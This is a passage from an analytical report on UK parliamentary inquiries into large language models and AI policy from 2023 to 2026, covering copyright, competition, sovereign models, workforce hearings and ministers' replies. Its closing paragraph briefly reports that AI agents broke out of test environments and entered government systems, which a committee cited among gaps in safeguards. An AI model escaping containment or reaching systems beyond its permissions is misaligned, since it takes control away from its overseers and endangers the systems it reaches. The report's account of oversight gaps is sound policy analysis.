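The committee departed furthest from Lawrence on copyright. He had told it that the distinction between reading and copying had broken down. The committee accepted that applying the law to LLMs was complex, but wrote that "the principles remain clear": copyright exists to reward creators, stop others from using their work without permission, and encourage innovation. It quoted Brooks, who gave evidence at the same hearing as Lawrence, for the developers' side of the argument.

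Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property lawyer at Brunel University London, told the committee that the comparison with reading was misleading because developers have a commercial purpose, while someone who reads a book for interest does not. In her view, the law should focus on why people copy a work rather than on the technical means.

The committee agreed that it was unfair for technology firms to profit from other people's work without permission or payment. It asked the government to say whether existing law gave enough protection, and to prepare new legislation if talks between the two sides had not succeeded by spring 2024. It also wanted rightsholders to be able to check what developers had used for training.

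Lawrence and the committee were partly answering different questions. He described how badly the law's categories fit the technology, while the committee set out what the law should achieve. He shared its worry about unpaid use. Bosher's argument is also weakened by the fact that people often read for commercial reasons, and a consultant who learns from a library book does not need a licence to sell the resulting advice. The stronger case against the developers is the scale of the copying and its effect on the market for the original work, which newspaper publishers stressed in their submissions.

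### The government's answers on competition and a sovereign model

The science secretary's reply, Donelan (2024), is dated 17 April. On competition, she cited a bill then before Parliament that would give the Competition and Markets Authority new powers over digital markets, but she did not adopt the explicit objective the committee had asked for. On regulatory capture, she noted that people joining the AI Safety Institute's research unit had to declare conflicts of interest.

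The committee was not satisfied, and in a letter of 2 May, Stowell (2024) repeated the request and explained that officials should consider competition when they design and review each new policy. She was "disappointed" by the response on capture, which she said needed to go beyond declarations of interest.

Donelan replied on 16 May, in a letter published by UK Parliament, that promoting competition was already a core objective of the government's plan for digital regulation. She added that the government had brought in technical experts without compromising its impartiality. Her point about competition is reasonable, although a general aim for digital markets is weaker than a test for every AI policy. Her point about experts does little to address the committee's warning about officials depending on a narrow pool of private-sector expertise, because many of the new experts came from leading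 AI companies.

Ministers turned down the sovereign LLM. Donelan called the market immature and fast-moving, and judged that developing such a model was "not suitable, and indeed may not be feasible" at that stage. The government would instead work on improving open models for its own use and keep the question under review. This was closer to the cheaper option Hogarth had mentioned at the first hearing than to anything the committee recommended. Ministers mentioned the cost of the infrastructure in their reply but gave no figure. Stowell did not return to the subject in her letter.

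The committee got more of what it wanted on smaller matters. The government was building a risk register that covered bias and misuse as well as catastrophes, and it had allocated £10 million to train and equip regulators. It said the AI Safety Institute had formed partnerships with ethicists and social researchers. It had already accepted the recommendations of an independent review of spin-outs from November 2023, so the committee can claim little credit for that, and the AI Council even less. Stowell similarly pointed out that many of the commercial and research schemes Donelan listed dated from before the shift towards safety.

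The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, when Labour was in government. In the debate, recorded in Hansard as *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Stowell still called for open competition to be an explicit objective. She was pleased that DSIT had begun publishing senior figures' conflicts of interest, a step towards the transparency the committee had recommended after questioning Hogarth about his investments.

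Two peers reopened the question of a sovereign model. Baroness Wheatcroft asked for fresh thinking because the government could end up relying on a few overseas companies to run essential services. She also regretted that ministers had cancelled a planned supercomputer in Edinburgh. Lord Knight wanted the government to explore a sovereign model for public services, but wondered whether Britain had "already missed the boat" on the most advanced LLMs and would do better to build on other people's models with its own data. Glenster and Gilbert had expressed much the same doubt in ai@cam's policy brief a year earlier.

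Lord Strasburger objected to how the report treated existential risk. He counted seven paragraphs on it out of 259 and was not willing to rely on the committee's "hope" that concern would decline.

### Copyright from 2024 to 2026

The sharpest disagreement was over copyright. In its April 2024 response, the government welcomed the licensing deals emerging between AI companies and rightsholders, according to the Copyright Agency's *UK Government responds to House of Lords report on Gen AI* (2024). It declined to say whether ministers would change the law. Stowell called the government's record "inadequate and deteriorating". She contrasted the roughly £400 million set aside for the AI Safety Institute with a series of failed round tables on copyright, and argued that inaction amounted to endorsing what technology firms were doing. Donelan conceded in her May letter that the law might need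 clarifying, but set no date.

In the November debate, Stowell warned the new government against an opt-out system for training data, according to Hansard. She would accept one only with transparency rules and a means of enforcement. Baroness Featherstone, another member of the committee, doubted that any opt-out could work, because artists do not control all the websites where their work appears.

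The government nevertheless proposed an opt-out a few weeks later. According to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), the creative industries overwhelmingly rejected the plan, and Parliament then used the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to make ministers report on their progress. They did so on 18 March 2026. The committee had meanwhile held a second inquiry, on AI, copyright and the creative industries. UK Parliament's *AI and copyright* (2025) dates the government's response to 15 May 2026, two years after the committee's original deadline for settling the dispute.

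## Evidence to House of Commons committees, from AI governance to business and work, 2022–2026

While the Lords were studying LLMs, a committee of MPs was running a longer inquiry into the governance of AI in general. ai@cam gave no evidence to that inquiry. Lawrence gave his evidence to a different Commons committee in April 2026, mostly about how British firms and public bodies could use AI.

### The inquiry into AI governance

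The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (the Commons science committee) opened its inquiry on 20 October 2022, about six weeks before ChatGPT's release. The inquiry examined how AI was affecting society and the economy, whether and how the government should regulate it, and the merits of ministers' proposals. The committee heard from 33 witnesses and published more than 100 written submissions. An interim report in August 2023 set out twelve challenges, including bias, copyright and access to computing power. The committee suggested an answer to each in its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published on 28 May, shortly before a general election.

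The lists of witnesses and submissions at the back of the report cover the whole inquiry and do not include ai@cam, Lawrence, Montgomery or the AI Council. Mihaela van der Schaar, who directs the Cambridge Centre for AI in Medicine, gave oral evidence, and the university's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy was one of several groups that submitted written evidence. Wendy Hall appeared in February 2023 as a Southampton professor, two months before the AI Council published the paper she had worked on with Lawrence. So where the report agrees with what Lawrence told the Lords, there is no reason to credit him or ai@cam.

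The committee agreed with Lawrence on several points. It thought the choice between open and closed models mattered less than whether the market was diverse enough to support both. It wanted the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to use its powers against abuses of market power, for instance by fining companies. It told regulators to concentrate on present harms and left existential risk mainly to the national security agencies. It was blunter than Lawrence about resources, calling the government's £10 million for regulators "clearly insufficient".

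The committee went much further than Lawrence on copyright. He had proposed no new law, but the committee thought a solution would inevitably involve payment for past infringements and licences for future use, and probably a new authority to run the system. It said the government should impose a solution if the two sides could not agree.

The committee was less consistent about human judgement. Like Lawrence, it did not want AI to replace human decision-makers, and it called for trained people to review every algorithmic decision that could affect someone's rights, such as those about insurance or recruitment. Yet it warned in its summary that the human reviewer "may be unequal to the power and complexity" of the model. A reviewer who can't follow a model's reasoning may approve whatever it produces. The committee proposed testing the outputs of such models more heavily, which helps to show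 how often a model is wrong but not whether it is wrong in a particular case.

### An objection to the word "race"

The Business and Trade Committee put AI and the future workforce first among its seven priorities for 2026, according to techUK's *Priorities for growth* (2026). It opened its inquiry on the subject in March. According to the Homecare Association's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the committee's call for evidence covered which sectors were adopting AI, which workers it would affect, and what was needed in infrastructure, skills, regulation and rights.

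The first hearing, on 14 April, had a rather different subject, which the committee advertised with a question about Britain's place in the "global race" to develop and regulate frontier AI. Lawrence and Hall formed the first panel, followed by Microsoft, a data-centre company and the trade association techUK, and then by a panel on investment. The transcript, the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), records that Lawrence introduced himself as a Cambridge professor and chief scientist of the company Trent AI, and that he did not mention ai@cam.

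Sarah Edwards, in the chair, asked how the race looked and where the UK stood in it. Lawrence objected to the word "race" because it implies a single winner. He thought the idea "extremely dangerous for the UK" because it would steer the country towards innovations that did nothing for its citizens' problems. He compared the mood since ChatGPT's release to Monty Python's *Life of Brian*, a film in which frightened people take an ordinary man for a prophet. He said governments and businesses were uncertain and so seized on simple, confident ideas. He wanted them to listen less to the heads of technology companies and more to citizens and businesses, who could describe long-standing problems in health, social care, security and education.

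John Cooper, a Conservative member, later gave an example of what Lawrence meant. At the ministers' hearing on 8 July, also published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he recalled a visit to Newcastle University, where staff told MPs that a household-name company had asked them to "Give us AI" but could not explain what it wanted the AI for.

Hall shared Lawrence's dislike of the race. She said much of the hype was about money, because the big AI companies were not making a profit and had to persuade customers that they needed the next product. She gave the example of Anthropic, which had just declared its Mythos model too dangerous to release. "They cry wolf all the time," she said, and recalled that OpenAI had made a similar announcement about a GPT model in 2019.

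Her scepticism looks less justified in hindsight. A company's warning can be right even if the company has a commercial motive for giving it, and seven months later the same committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the most capable models were advancing faster than the ability to manage their risks.

### Skills, managers and "campus UK"

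Justin Madders, a Labour member, asked what Britain was good at. Lawrence answered human capital, or people's knowledge and skills, which he thought was a strength across Europe. He called it a major failing of British policy not to look more at what European partners were doing. He said Germany was using public money to keep its established industries competitive, while Finland was trying to create start-ups, drawing on the many skilled people available after Nokia's decline. Britain was somewhere between the two. It gained about as many skilled people as it lost, unlike Italy, which educated many who then left.

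He also warned that the education that produced today's workforce would not be the right one in 20 years. He recommended helping people already in work to take up AI, above all in small and medium-sized firms in less productive sectors, which earlier digital technologies had left behind. He said managers needed training too, because well-managed companies adopt the technology faster. In his experience, businesses tended to go "all in or all out", but they needed a measured sense of what AI could and couldn't do.

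The panel said little else about work. Hall thought that change was coming more slowly than Silicon Valley claimed, "even on jobs, which I am sure we will come to", but neither witness went on to discuss which jobs AI might remove or what should happen to the people who held them. Members asked almost entirely about competitiveness, so they were as responsible for the gap as the witnesses. The Commons science committee had been more specific in 2024, when it asked for a government review of AI's effects on employment and a plan to retrain workers at risk. The Business and Trade Committee took up the subject at its last hearing, in July, where the witnesses included Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, and the Trades Union Congress.

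Lawrence thought almost nowhere else could match the UK's concentration of research and teaching within reach by train, which he called "campus UK". But he said universities had little reason to help local firms, because the rewards went to Nobel prizes and the cover of *Nature*. He wanted academics to earn as much credit for appearing on the front of the local paper, "for the right reasons". He said less famous universities were already helping locally, and cited Lincoln's work with farmers and robotics and Bournemouth's with local hospitals.

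He knew of these cases partly from reviewing work for the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment that helps decide how much research funding each university gets. The framework already gives marks for effects outside academia, so Lawrence must have wanted those marks to count for more, or the assessors to value local work more highly, but he didn't specify which.

### What £20,000 bought in South Cambridgeshire

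The firmest challenge came from Joshua Reynolds, a Liberal Democrat, who cited a 2025 government study in which one in three leaders in the UK's AI sector were considering moving overseas, mostly to the United States. He asked what was holding Britain back. Hall replied that she and Lawrence, at least, were staying. Lawrence questioned who counted as an AI leader, then turned to the advice that ministers receive. He said that people with "supply-side interests", such as those who provide infrastructure, dominated this advice, and that this had led to a series of deals with American companies to deploy AI, supposedly in the public's interest.

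Lawrence contrasted this with the AI summit in India, where he had watched the heads of AI companies grow uncomfortable when they had to talk about Indian farmers. He also warned of a repeat of the Horizon scandal, in which errors in the Post Office's accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of sub-postmasters. He presented Horizon as an example of what happens when an organisation imposes technology from the centre without involving the people who have to use it.

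Reynolds pressed further, saying that Britain also lacked large-scale funding and people with the right skills in the right places. "So much of this is addressable without massive funding," Lawrence answered, and described a project with South Cambridgeshire District Council. Council staff had already formed clubs to learn about AI, and researchers from Cambridge and Liverpool were now helping planning officers build and deploy their own tools, at a cost of about £20,000. Four months into the work, after announcements that Google would solve planning across the country, someone emailed Lawrence to ask what "this Google thing" meant for the project. He recommended more support networks to help organisations learn from one another. Alison Griffiths, a Conservative, invited him to present his ideas to her local council.

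The project is good evidence that council staff want such tools and that trying them out is cheap. But Lawrence gave no figures for the time saved or the quality of the decisions, and a pilot in one district is weak evidence of what it would cost to maintain a system in every planning authority. The project also did not address Reynolds's point that companies needing a great deal of capital to grow may go abroad to find it.

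Lawrence did not oppose all spending on computing. When Cooper asked about the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, he called it welcome but "minimal", because the extra computing power was only about three times what better processors would deliver anyway. His figure is roughly right if processors double in performance every two years. The government promises twenty times as much public AI computing by 2030. Better processors would give nearly six times as much after five years with the same number of machines, which leaves a factor of about three and a half for the government to add.

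### Agents, and Hall's doubts about them

Dan Aldridge, a Labour member, asked whether Britain had "effectively outsourced" the development of AI models to private billionaires with no loyalty to the country. Hall said yes. Lawrence said the companies were not evil but had different incentives, and their interests clearly did not match those of British citizens.

He was more optimistic about orchestration, which he told the committee was a "total game changer". In orchestration, software directs existing AI models through a task, so nobody has to train a new one. He mentioned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and OpenClaw, an open-source one. He said an 11-year-old could do it, and he expected more progress over the next decade from orchestration than from individual models. Until now, companies that could afford teams of software engineers had built systems and imposed them on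 everyone else, but in future a nurse might found a company that helps nurses with data entry. He therefore thought Cooper was wrong to focus on how attractive Britain was to AI companies.

Hall agreed about the opportunity but not about how easy it was. "I would challenge Neil a little bit," she said. She argued that anyone can now produce software, but someone has to check it at every step, and it will never be completely accurate. She therefore saw a need for an assurance industry, in which specialists test and evaluate AI products before release. She thought Britain could lead the world in it, given the AI Security Institute and a new centre for AI measurement at the National Physical Laboratory. She also supported professional standards for developers and wanted a trained "AI champion" in every organisation.

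Her objection is a serious problem for Lawrence's plan, because a planning officer who builds a tool may understand planning very well but miss an error in the code. Small organisations are the least likely to employ anyone who would notice it.

Orchestration also leaves Britain more dependent on foreign suppliers than Lawrence acknowledged. Claude Code runs on Anthropic's models, and a council that builds its services on them needs continued access. At the July hearing Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, said that the United States had delayed British access to certain advanced models in recent weeks. Open models reduce this risk, and Hall wanted her students to be able to use Chinese ones, which she described as innovative and efficient. She said that British research security rules would not allow it. She understood the reasons for the rules, but compared them to refusing a cancer drug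 because a Chinese company had made it.

### One action for the government

Griffiths finished by asking each witness for the single action that would do most for the UK's competitiveness. Hall wanted money to go to people around the country rather than to central schemes, so that they could build examples for others to copy, as early web designers had. Without action, she said, Britain would "slip off the radar". She also wanted better advice for ministers. Since the AI Council ended, she could see no independent advice reaching them.

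Lawrence chose to support the CMA. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets it set rules for the most powerful technology firms. He had urged ministers to press on with the bill in his letter of June 2023. He believed large companies had persuaded people that a pro-innovation regulator should favour those companies, an idea he called "disastrous". He thought the existing powers, properly used, would make room for smaller British firms without much new legislation. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, said he fully agreed.

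Lawrence presented this as help for the demand side, meaning the firms and public bodies that use AI, but a competition regulator acts on suppliers. It can stop a dominant firm from shutting out a start-up and give a hospital more products to choose from. The hospital still needs someone who knows what to ask for.

### "AI Policy's Missing Half"

Lawrence (2026) filled in some of what was missing two weeks later in *AI Policy's Missing Half*, a first-person reflection on the hearing published on ai@cam's website on 28 April. He signed the post as chair of ai@cam and linked its argument to Cambridge's work with local authorities. It is therefore closer to a statement of ai@cam's position than anything he told the MPs, although it is still his own account.

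He argued that the government had arranged for foreign capital and software and had mistaken these inputs for the results the country wanted, which were higher productivity, better public services and good jobs. Achieving those results required adoption, which meant building tools, changing how institutions run and training people to use the tools. He granted that partnerships with large technology companies, a sovereign AI unit and a target for computing power might be necessary, but wrote that most such measures were "reflexes", though each looked like a decision.

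The post turned his scattered answers into a programme with six parts:

- close the gap in AI adoption between large and small firms;
- invest in management and in organisations' capacity to absorb new tools;
- support open innovation, including open-source software;
- use public procurement to open up markets and give British suppliers a first customer;
- value universities for the capability they build;
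- treat public trust, transparency and accountability as conditions for adoption, not as obstacles to it.

The main addition is procurement. Lawrence had not raised it at the hearing, but the AI Council had made the public sector's role as an early customer central to its December 2022 memo. Procurement also fixes the weakness in his answer to Griffiths, because a public body with money to spend and a clear idea of its needs is a source of demand in the ordinary sense.

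Lawrence did not estimate the programme's cost or put its parts in order, and his central complaint needs more support than he gave it. He wrote that almost everyone advising the government had a supply-side interest, but he did not name or count these advisers. He is himself chief scientist of an AI company, an interest he had declared to the committee but which is missing from the note about him beneath the post. His complaint could still be right, and Hall had independently told the MPs that she did not know where ministers were getting their advice.

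### Ministers and the committee since April

By July ministers were using similar language. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the Business and Trade Committee that the government was putting most of its effort into spreading the use of AI and was not spending heavily on a frontier LLM of its own. He said he and the Secretary of State had brought with them a shift towards "small tech rather than big tech". Blair McDougall, the minister for small business, thought adoption was already wide but often shallow, because many people were still experimenting and unsure how far to trust the technology.

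They did not accept that the supply side needed no government help. Byrne asked whether the government should rethink its AI growth zones, areas where it speeds up planning for data centres, since many of the beneficiaries were American. Narayan called the zones "foundational". He argued that without computing power in Britain there would be no home-grown companies at the heart of the NHS or national security, and one of his first acts in the job had been to negotiate for 100,000 specialised AI chips. His argument is good for sensitive uses such as defence, but weaker for a small manufacturer, which can rent computing from anywhere and is more likely to lack a manager who understands the product. McDougall's help for such firms included meetings in Downing Street with the big companies that sell AI services, so part of the government's demand-side policy still relied on the suppliers.

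Byrne called the ministers the final panel of the Business and Trade Committee's inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*. In early November the inquiry's page still listed no report or government response.

By then the committee had turned to safety. On 13 October it questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, and the next day it announced an open-ended inquiry (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The inquiry's first report, *Guardrails for growth*, appeared on 18 November. Near the beginning, the committee cited Hall's answers at the April hearing to support the idea that Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance.

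The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also argued that AI would not spread through the economy unless people trusted it, much as Lawrence had in the last part of his programme, but it drew a more demanding conclusion. AI agents had recently broken out of test environments and entered government systems, and the committee identified ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to examine models before release, make companies report incidents or halt a deployment. Lawrence had assured MPs that existing competition powers could do a great deal without much new law. That may be true of the market for AI, but competition powers do not let anyone inspect a dangerous model or stop its release.
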